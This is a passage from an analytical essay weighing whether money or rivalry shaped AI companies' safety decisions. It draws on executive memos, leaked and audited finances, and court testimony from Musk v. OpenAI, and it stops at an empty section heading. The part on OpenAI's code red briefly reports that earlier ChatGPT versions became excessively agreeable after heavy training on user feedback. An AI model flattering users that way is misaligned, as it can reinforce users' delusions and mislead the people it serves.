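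But executives write memos to motivate staff, and a rival motivates people better than a loan repayment does. A chief executive who was worried about cash might write about Google instead, which biases this kind of evidence towards rivalry. Amodei leads Anthropic's staff through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). His messages are attempts to persuade as well as records of what he thinks. Executives also address staff to reassure them. Reuters reported that after Google reshuffled its AI leadership in 2026 and its shares fell 4% in a day, two of its AI leaders held a meeting of the whole DeepMind unit to calm staff.

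Executives know that memos leak, so they may also be writing for investors and journalists. Leaks are usually partial, and reporters choose the sentences that make news, so a paragraph about testing schedules could go unreported. Even a complete memo may name a threat without listing what the company cut to meet it.

### Google's code red and Brin's call for speed

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) compared this to pulling the fire alarm. Search advertising, Google's main source of income, was at stake. Google's share of the American search advertising market had been 67% in 2016, and forecasters expected it to be 54% in 2023, according to The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?* Google had lost market share to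 companies such as Amazon, but the magazine thought only chatbots threatened the business's existence.

Alphabet was protecting future revenue from a rival. It had no trouble paying its bills, having made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation that related more directly to safety decisions. Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and wanted its ethics reviewers to approve products faster. This is good evidence that rivalry can change how even a very rich company reviews its products.

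In a February 2025 note to hundreds of Google DeepMind employees, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google would have to "turbocharge our efforts". The Verge published the full note in *Google’s co-founder tells AI staff to stop “building nanny products”*. Brin recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot", according to *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025).

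Brin used "nanny products" to mean products with too many filters. He didn't distinguish between filters that stop a chatbot from discussing elections and those that stop it from helping with weapons. His reasons were the race and a belief that Google should trust its users, so the note is evidence of competitive and product motives, not of a need for money. Less than a month later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The note makes it more plausible that haste explains the missing card, though Brin had asked for longer hours and fewer filters, not for fewer safety reports.

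### Amodei's message on Gulf investment

Amodei was much more open about money in July 2025. He told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, which cites a copy of the message that WIRED obtained. The American Bazaar reports that he wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money.

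The admission is credible because it embarrassed Amodei, who had argued publicly that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Anthropic also acted on the message by accepting money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in its funding round that September.

Financial pressure probably changed this decision, since a richer Anthropic could have kept refusing such money. But The American Bazaar explains that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive. Without rivals, it could have grown more slowly on the money it had. Financial and competitive pressure therefore both seem to have been necessary for the decision.

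Accepting an investor's money isn't a safety decision unless the investor gains influence over testing or releases, and the published extracts don't suggest this happened. The message is still relevant to Anthropic's later choices because it shows that Amodei would compromise on a principle when he thought the company's place at the frontier depended on it. Seven months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

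### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 Altman told OpenAI's staff he was declaring a "code red". "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). The main threat was Google, whose Gemini 3, released two weeks earlier, had beaten OpenAI's best software on several measures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT.

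OpenAI had some reason to worry. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites preliminary figures showing that visits to ChatGPT fell to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini rose 14.3% to 1.35 billion. Gemini's app had gained 200 million monthly users since July.

Altman postponed several projects to free up staff and computing power. Journalists' lists of these projects differ, as often happens with partial leaks. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* cites a Wall Street Journal account listing advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping. Kahn and colleagues add a wider e-commerce service. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, cites a later Journal report that Altman also paused work on the video app Sora and on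 developing AGI.

| Postponed project | Likely effect on OpenAI's finances |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Delayed new revenue |
| Shopping agents and e-commerce | Delayed new revenue |
| Pulse and health agents | Unclear |
| Sora | Probably saved money, since video uses a lot of computing power |
| Longer-term work on AGI | Saved computing power, with little loss of revenue soon |

OpenAI's decision to delay advertising points to rivalry more than to an immediate need for cash. A company that couldn't pay its bills would be unlikely to put off a new source of income to make its existing chatbot faster and more reliable. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI was counting on several of the delayed projects to help it break even by 2030. However, the delay cost OpenAI little income, because its advertising business had not yet started and it began testing advertisements ten weeks after the memo.

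#### The launch of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reports that executives denied to reporters that the model was a response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) notes that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have built it before the memo.

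The Verge's sources contradicted the executives on the launch date. According to the sources in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the target to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. Most of what the executives said could still be true, since a company can spend many months building a model and then hurry the last two weeks. But Altman's memo makes The Verge's account of the date more believable, because he had just told the whole company to treat Google's progress as an emergency.

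Some employees reportedly asked for a later launch so that they could improve the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. This is the most useful detail for an outsider because it shows that people inside the company saw a drawback to the earlier date. But the improvements could as easily have been to spreadsheets as to safeguards, and the article doesn't mention a request for more safety testing. Simo said OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety protocols.

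The code red came closer to raising a safety question over how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reports that staff worried about relying more on user feedback, because earlier versions had become excessively agreeable when OpenAI trained them too heavily on it. Flattery can keep people using a chatbot, but it can also reinforce a delusion. OpenAI could be tempted to use that feedback either to win users from Google or to sell more subscriptions, so the staff's worry doesn't show which motive was at work.

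OpenAI also declares code reds more often than the name suggests. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen described them as a way of focusing staff on one topic. OpenAI declared earlier ones in response to DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. Altman expects one or two a year, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Winds Down Latest 'Code Red' After Gemini 3*, and OpenAI planned for the latest one to last eight weeks. Two a year of that length would cover 31% of the calendar, so about the same share of launches would fall within a code red by chance.

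#### Market share as future revenue

Anyone who suspects a financial motive can reply that market share brings future revenue. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models became better than OpenAI's, it would "basically" kill OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers. Google might also give Gemini away and destroy the market for ChatGPT subscriptions. Keegan connects the code red to $1.4 trillion of deals that OpenAI would struggle to pay for if its main product became less popular. On this view, Altman gave up a little revenue in the winter to protect far more later.

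This is probably partly true. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman warned staff of economic headwinds from increased competition. But if every response to a rival counts as financial pressure, the term no longer distinguishes anything. It is more useful to ask what OpenAI would have done with Google's money. Google had declared its own code red while making $60 billion a year, so a rich OpenAI would probably have declared one too. Rivalry therefore explains the declaration well. But a rich OpenAI could have afforded more engineers and chips and might not have needed to postpone advertising, so limited resources may explain why it delayed other projects.

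### Messages to staff in 2026

Altman reportedly told staff in March 2026 that OpenAI's next model, code-named Spud, could "really accelerate the economy" and might be ready within weeks. He also handed off oversight of safety to concentrate on data centres, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Intelligibberish is a small blog, so the account needs confirmation. If it is accurate, OpenAI's need for infrastructure took up time that its chief executive had spent on safety, though whoever took over that role may have been just as careful and less distracted.

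Executives can also give staff reasons other than money or rivalry. In June, Altman told staff that the government had asked for GPT-5.6's staggered release, according to The Information.

Some of the year's messages concerned slowing down. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, besides its two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run in August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that these resources included more computing power for studying how its models reason and act. OpenAI told all this to the press, so it is weaker evidence than an order to staff would be.

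At an all-staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a further step, a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI would still have to pay for computing during a pause, even if rivals joined, so an agreement wouldn't solve a cash shortage. Altman's interest in one therefore suggests that he was more worried about falling behind than about running short of cash. The two concerns are linked, however, because a company that falls behind can lose customers and the revenue they bring. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to look serious about safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable competitor.

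OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A developer in that position could pause a training run, use the chips to serve paying customers and earn more money in the short term. A slowdown is therefore not always a financial sacrifice. To judge whether it was, an outsider would need to know how the developer used the chips.

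### What would count as near-proof

To come close to proving a financial motive, a memo would have to connect a specific need for money to a specific safety measure. For example, a company's finance chief and head of research might write to its testing team on 20 August: "We planned six weeks of biological tests. We can't make October's data-centre payment unless the model is on sale by 15 September, so stop after two. If the bank extends our loan before then, run the other four."

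The last sentence is the most important because it states that the company would have kept testing if it had had more money. Without that sentence, a reader could suppose that the managers thought two weeks was enough and mentioned the payment only to hurry people along. It also matters that the writers had the authority to shorten the tests and gave their reason before the tests stopped, so they couldn't have made it up afterwards.

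An investigator would still want the complete, authenticated text. If the finance chief warned in the next paragraph that a rival would launch on 16 September, rivalry alone might have caused the cut. The investigator would also want to check the payment and the shortage against the company's accounts, since a finance chief can exaggerate both, and to confirm from the testing records that the team stopped early.

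Vaguer wording is much weaker evidence than a memo that links a need for money to a changed decision about a safety measure. "We can't afford to wait" could refer to cash or to a competitor. "We need a win before the funding round" gives a financial reason to hurry but doesn't show that anyone skipped a test. In his message about Gulf investment, Amodei explicitly cited a need for money and described a changed decision, but the decision wasn't about a safety measure. Brin complained about filters, some of which may be safeguards, but didn't mention a need for money. Altman's code red made OpenAI postpone work, but none of the postponed projects that journalists listed was a safety project.

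Executives have good reason not to write the imaginary memo, even if it would be accurate. Staff may leak it, and a court may order the company to produce it, so executives are likely to settle such a question in conversation. The lack of a leaked memo like this one is therefore only weak evidence that money played no part.

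## Leaked accounts and anonymous reporting

Leaked accounts can show how much money a company had when it made a safety decision. Reporters obtained many financial figures for OpenAI and Anthropic before either company had published any accounts, and later documents have made it possible to check some of them. Most of the numbers were accurate. The worst mistakes came from people misunderstanding what a number measured.

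### Microsoft's payments and OpenAI's revenue

In November 2025 the technology writer Ed Zitron, a well-known critic of the AI industry, published figures from leaked documents in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. The figures covered what OpenAI paid Microsoft for inference, which means running its models to produce answers, in Microsoft's data centres, and the share of its revenue that OpenAI gave Microsoft. That share was reportedly 20%, so Zitron multiplied those payments by five to estimate OpenAI's revenue.

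| Period | Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Payments × 5 | Revenue according to other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $494 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion (audited) |
| First half of 2025 | $455 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion (press) |
| First nine months of 2025 | $866 million | $4.33 billion | Not available |
| All of 2025 | Not in the leak | Not available | $13.07 billion (audited) |

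At first Zitron described most of his estimates as minimums, because the documents might leave out some revenue. But he also wrote that he couldn't see how OpenAI would reach the $13 billion it projected for 2025. By April 2026 he was less cautious. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes him calling $13 billion "very unlikely" because it would have required $8 billion in one quarter. He also put sales for the first half of 2025 at "a mere $2.27 billion".

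In June Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times independently verified them. The accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025. CNBC's anonymous sources had already put revenue at $13.1 billion, according to The Daily Upside.

Multiplying the payments by five works only if OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of all its revenue, the documents listed every payment, and each payment was for sales in the same period. At least one of these assumptions was wrong, because the method yields only two-thirds of OpenAI's audited revenue for 2024. Zitron had noted that it might miss the money Microsoft paid OpenAI for sales of OpenAI's models. But according to the accounts, Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in 2025, far too little to explain the difference.

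A delay in the payments fits better. If Microsoft received its share two quarters after the sales, the payments for 2024's sales would be those from July 2024 to June 2025. These came to $762 million, which implies revenue of $3.81 billion, within 3% of the audited figure. Zitron rejects this kind of explanation, saying that the amounts belong to the quarters he listed. Outsiders can't settle the point without the documents.

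The claim about a single $8 billion quarter seems to have come from the same mistake, since subtracting $4.33 billion from $13.07 billion leaves $8.74 billion for the last three months. If OpenAI instead earned $4.3 billion in the first half, it needed to average $4.4 billion over the last two quarters, which is believable given that it earned $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Zitron also assumed that "cost of revenue", the direct cost of serving customers, was the same as spending on inference. His documents showed $8.67 billion of inference spending in nine months, about twice the revenue he had estimated. In the audited accounts, cost of revenue was $7.5 billion for the whole year. If both sets of documents are right, OpenAI counted some inference under another heading, probably research, since researchers also run models to test them. Zitron's first interpretation implied that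 OpenAI spent about $2 serving customers for every dollar of sales, but the accounts show that it spent 57 cents.

This error could also have misled people about safety. Zitron published his estimates a few weeks before Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025. Anyone who trusted the estimates would have thought OpenAI was close to running out of money, and might have blamed the urgency of the code red on that.

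### Reconciling OpenAI's losses for 2025

Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* reports a loss of $38.5 billion. The accounts contain several other loss figures, and commentators can choose which to cite. The table shows how these figures are related.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Costs and expenses | −34.00 |
| **Operating loss** | **−20.92** |
| Change in the value of investors' rights (no cash paid) | −41.55 |
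| Interest and other items | +2.12 |
| **Net loss** | **−60.35** |
| Share of the loss assigned to other owners | +21.82 |
| **Loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

The $41.55 billion charge arose because OpenAI's investors used to hold rights that could convert into ordinary shares. Under American accounting rules, those rights counted as liabilities, so OpenAI appeared to owe its investors more whenever its valuation rose. OpenAI restructured late in 2025, and a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge shouldn't recur.

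The $21.82 billion is the part of the loss that belongs to outside owners of stakes within the group. Assigning it to them divides the total loss among the owners but doesn't reduce it, although Zitron wrote that OpenAI had lowered its loss by "removing" these costs.

The same person told the Financial Times that the loss was about $8 billion, excluding a one-off charge of roughly $30 billion. The $8 billion apparently comes from the $38.53 billion loss attributable to OpenAI, because it is about 60% more than the 2024 attributable loss of $5.09 billion. It therefore leaves out the other owners' share of the ordinary losses. Without the $41.55 billion charge, the whole group lost $18.8 billion.

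The operating loss is more relevant to financial pressure than the net loss, since it shows how far sales fell short of the cost of running the business. Cash is more relevant still, because a company can survive losses as long as it has the cash to pay its bills. Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026) cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI burned $8.5 billion of cash in 2025, which is close to the adjusted loss but measures something different. OpenAI ended the year with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash, and that cash would last nearly three years at the 2025 rate.

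OpenAI was therefore not about to run out of cash, but it still depended on investors. Blake also cites internal projections that OpenAI would use up about $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030, an average of $56 billion a year. A company that expects to use up that much cash has to keep investors confident even while it can easily pay its bills.

The $41.55 billion charge, by contrast, is slight evidence against financial pressure. It grew because investors thought OpenAI was worth more, and a rising valuation makes it easier to raise money. The charge makes up most of the $60 billion net loss, so the size of that loss is weak evidence that OpenAI was desperate.

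### The $20 billion correction to OpenAI's run rate

Run-rate revenue can differ from a year's revenue even when both figures are right. OpenAI said it had reached $20 billion of annualised revenue in 2025, well above the $13.07 billion figure for the year's revenue. Growth during the year would be enough to explain the gap, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* suggested that the explanation was probably "funky business math". KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, which carries a Reuters report, gives run rates of $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion at the start of 2026. If the rate rose steadily between those figures during 2025, it averaged $13 billion, which is close to the figure for the year's revenue.

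OpenAI's run rate caused more serious confusion in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Axios cited anonymous sources who said it was nearly $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that it was approaching $50 billion.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure of $70 billion was an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own. With gross counting, if a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net counting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. Axios had described this difference on 3 September in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, but didn't say in its $70 billion story which method the figure used.

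Accounts conflict over where the figure came from. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, notes that Reuters reported OpenAI had indicated it to investors at an event, while a CNN source said it didn't come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to an estimate one investor made after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the run rate had grown 70% in three months. These accounts may describe the same event, if the investor heard a growth rate and calculated the total from it.

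OpenAI's second-quarter revenue gives some reason to doubt the higher figure. It was $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion annualized, and 70% growth would raise that to about $46 billion. For 70% growth to reach $70 billion, the annual run rate at the end of June would have had to be $41 billion, more than 50% above the quarter's average.

Gross counting may not explain the whole $20 billion either. Reuters calculated that cloud partners keep about 16% of what customers pay for Anthropic's models through them. If OpenAI's partners took the same cut, they would need to sell $125 billion a year for their share to reach $20 billion. If they kept 80%, as Microsoft reportedly did when it sold OpenAI's models, they would need to sell $25 billion. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would settle this.

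The correction didn't change how much money OpenAI kept. On a $100 sale with a $16 cut, the developer keeps $84 whether it records $100 of revenue and $16 of expense (gross) or $84 of revenue (net). But the lower figure could have worried investors during OpenAI's funding round. Bloomberg reported on 9 October that OpenAI had told potential investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year. That forecast is better evidence of pressure than either run rate, because it gave managers a target and a date.

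The mistake also affects how expensive a safety decision appears. The day before Axios published its story, OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone who relied on the $70 billion figure would have underestimated how much OpenAI needed the sales.

### Anthropic's leaked figures and its later filing

Parts of Anthropic's finances leaked through draft filings and investor pitches before the company published its S-1 in October 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). The table compares the figures Anthropic later filed with press reports relayed by Quartz (2026), Fortune (2026) and Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

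| Figure for 2026 | Press reports | Anthropic's filings |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.8 billion (May), $4.73 billion (August) | $4.7 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue | $10.9 billion projected (May), over $11.5 billion (August) | $11.6 billion |
| Second-quarter operating profit | $559 million projected (May) | $974 million |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion (October) | About $17 billion |

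The revenue reports were all within about 6% of the final figures, but the actual operating profit was 74% higher than the projection. Profit is the small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can change it a lot. A leaked projection is therefore better evidence of how big a company is than of whether it will soon run short of money.

Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), based on an unpublished prospectus, reported that Anthropic had $518 billion of computing obligations and planned to spend that sum "in coming year". Reuters almost certainly meant "coming years", since Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its later filing showed an even larger total spread over roughly two decades. A reader who took the sentence literally would wrongly think that Anthropic faced bankruptcy within months.

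The total also went out of date quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the October filing, 70% of which Anthropic couldn't cancel. A week later, the company reported $895.4 billion of commitments in an amendment. Anthropic warns on the cover of the S-1 that the information is incomplete and may change.

Anthropic's reported losses, like OpenAI's, need to be broken down. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes and other financing, mainly because Anthropic's valuation had risen (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The operating loss was $693 million. Day-to-day operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, though Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of customer and supplier payments.

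Two correct figures can also appear to contradict each other. In a court filing, Anthropic's finance chief put its revenue at more than "$5 billion to date", while the company was reporting a run rate of up to $19 billion. According to a Reuters article quoted in a forum thread started by latinodev, the $5 billion covered 2023 to December 2025. The prospectus supports this. Revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $0.4 billion in 2024 and a total of about $5 billion for the two years.

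### A checklist for leaks

The same questions help with leaks about money and about safety. The safety examples in the table are hypothetical unless they name a company.

| Question | Leaks about money | Leaks about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Is the figure audited or projected? | Anthropic's profit was far above the leaked projection. | A plan for six weeks of tests doesn't show that anyone ran them. |
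| Did the reporter see the whole document? | Zitron had Microsoft's payments but couldn't fully explain the gap with reported revenue. | An extract may include a failed test but omit the later fix. |
| What do the terms mean? | "Revenue" can be gross or net, and "loss" can include charges that cost no cash. | "Days of testing" may cover only one outside group. |
| How many sources are independent? | Many outlets reported the same leaked accounts. | Three employees may have heard about a meeting from one colleague. |
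| What does the leaker gain? | An investor benefits if others think the company is growing fast. | A tester may want more time, and a manager may want credit for caution. |
| How did the company reply? | OpenAI didn't dispute the $70 billion figure. | A denial with dates and model versions is easier to check than a general assurance. |
| Did later evidence confirm it? | Audited accounts supported CNBC's sources. | A system card or sworn testimony may give the test dates. |

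Most of the trouble with these financial leaks came from how terms were defined. Much of the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team was also about definitions, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as a team.

Trusting documents over anonymous people would have been a mistake with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, because CNBC's unnamed sources gave the right total and Zitron drew the wrong conclusion from real documents. His scepticism about the industry was no reason to dismiss his evidence, though, since the accounts he obtained in June were genuine. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* lists five outlets, including Reuters, that republished those figures and credited only the Financial Times. A reader who counted their reports as separate sources would have mistaken one leak for several.

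A company's silence is weak evidence about whether a leaked account is accurate. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the accurate accounts. OpenAI also did not correct the misleading $70 billion figure for more than a week.

Most of the errors made the companies look worse off financially than they were. Zitron's estimate understated OpenAI's revenue by about half, headline losses included very large non-cash charges, and Reuters seems to have reported many years of Anthropic's bills as a single year's. Only the $70 billion run rate made a company look better off. Someone looking for financial motives should therefore be especially careful with leaks that suggest a crisis.

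The good record of financial leaks doesn't show that safety leaks are reliable. Auditors check revenue against shared rules, and listed companies have to publish the result. No comparable standard defines what counts as a week of testing, and much of what insiders allege about safety never appears in a public document, so a false report about safety can go uncorrected for years.

### What accurate accounts leave open

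Accounts work best as a hoop test, because they can rule out an explanation that depends on a cash shortage. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, after an operating loss of just over $8 billion that year. Even without its February funding round, it could have covered losses at that rate for about two and a half more years. This strengthens the case that a cash shortage didn't make it drop its commitment to pause.

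OpenAI's accounts don't rule out financial pressure, because its operating loss and projected need for cash were both large. But the same loss applies equally to every decision OpenAI made in 2025, and the time METR had with OpenAI's models that year ranged from one to three weeks. Pressure that lasted all year can't by itself explain why some tests were shorter than others.

Monthly cash figures would help show whether testing became shorter when money was tight, but they wouldn't show what the people in charge of testing knew. A research chief who cut a test might never have seen the cash forecast, and a finance chief worried about cash might have had no say in the testing schedule.

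Financial accounts also don't itemize most spending on safety. OpenAI reported $19.18 billion of research and development spending in 2025 as a single figure, so an outsider can't tell whether spending on safety tests rose or fell. Even a detailed breakdown wouldn't show why spending changed, since managers might have cut a test because they thought it was useless.

Heavy losses are so common among independent AI developers that finding them in a developer's accounts is only weak evidence that money drove a safety decision. Suppose an outsider gives a 30% chance that money caused a particular cut in testing, and that accounts would show heavy losses in 95% of cases where money was the cause and in 80% of cases where it wasn't. Learning of heavy losses then raises the probability to only about 34%.

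## Court evidence, securities filings and legally required disclosures

Sworn testimony and securities filings are more reliable than leaks because false statements in them carry greater legal risks. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and a company that misleads investors when it sells them shares may have to cover their losses, while people who leak a wrong figure to a reporter rarely face consequences. However, the law rarely forces anyone to explain why a company launched a model in May rather than July.

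### What each channel compels

| Channel | What the law compels | Who chooses what the public sees | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and testimony | Both sides hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer under oath | Lawyers pick the exhibits, and the judge can seal trade secrets | Up to five years in federal prison for perjury |
| A complaint | Nothing from the accused company | The person or government that sues | Judges can punish baseless claims |
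| A share offering | Accounts, ownership and the main risks to investors | The company, its lawyers and its banks, after comments from SEC staff | Investors can recover losses, and deliberate lies are a crime |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The developer, which may redact trade secrets and security details | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer, with similar redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
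| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | A framework and model reports, which go to the EU's AI Office | The developer, which publishes summaries at most | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Lawsuits reach more of a company's internal records than other sources do, because discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over its documents) covers private messages and drafts. Most of this material never becomes public. Lawyers show the court the pages that help their client, and if the two sides settle, the rest usually stays in their files. The complaint that opens a lawsuit is much weaker evidence than these documents, because it contains one side's accusations and the accused company generally can't sue for defamation over them.

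Liability is unusually strict for the prospectus, the part of an S-1 that investors receive. People who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by a false or missing fact in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But the fact has to matter to investors, and a skipped biological test could matter a great deal to the public while hardly affecting the share price.

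### The testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now controls its rival xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) points out that he also stood to gain if the case held back a competitor. Because the dispute was about OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business, safety reviews came up mainly as evidence of whether Sam Altman could be trusted.

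The Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft used to assess models before release, conducted these reviews. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department didn't think a new model needed to go through the board. She said this was false, according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

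Murati's testimony is specific, sworn and easy to check, since Kwon could contradict it. She has founded an AI company and might gain from OpenAI's embarrassment, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive after the board removed him in 2023. She complained less about safety than about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he undermined her in her job. If her account is right, Altman tried to avoid a safety review and failed. Skipping it would have saved time, which he could have wanted in order to meet a launch date or a sales target, or simply because he was impatient.

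Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Accounts of who released which model conflict, partly because this episode is easily confused with Murati's. Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*, treats the two as separate. In her account, Microsoft tested the still unreleased GPT-4 in India in the winter of 2022, and the model that Altman and Murati discussed was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. This fits Campbell's testimony, so the India test was run by Microsoft, not OpenAI, and used the earlier model.

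The distinction affects what the episode says about money. Microsoft was highly profitable and hoped to take search users from Google, so a shortage of cash can't explain its hurry. OpenAI's part was a failure to enforce the review or tell its directors about the lapse. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the release as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in 2023. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the board doubted he was telling it enough to let it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had also "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. (Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.)

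Campbell testified more generally that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and later became "more like a product-focused organization". She made this claim under oath, but like Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products", it doesn't show why OpenAI changed.

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That is a fair reply to Musk, but it doesn't address the evidence about the Deployment Safety Board. Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI publishes its safety framework and model evaluations, but declined to tell TechCrunch how it currently approaches AGI alignment.

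Altman also gave the clearest sworn statement about money. He argued that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI. This implies that OpenAI could have stayed as it was if it had not needed the capital. The claim is somewhat weaker evidence because it helped his defence, and it concerns the company's structure rather than a test or a launch. Still, the structure brought in investors who expect a return, so any later pressure from them would result from that need for capital.

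When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. This was his opinion, and he did not name any decision that xAI had made differently because of money.

In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so OpenAI won. The court never decided whether Altman had misled Murati or whether OpenAI had put money ahead of safety, so neither side can cite the verdict as an answer to those questions.

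### California's complaint and the wrongful-death suits

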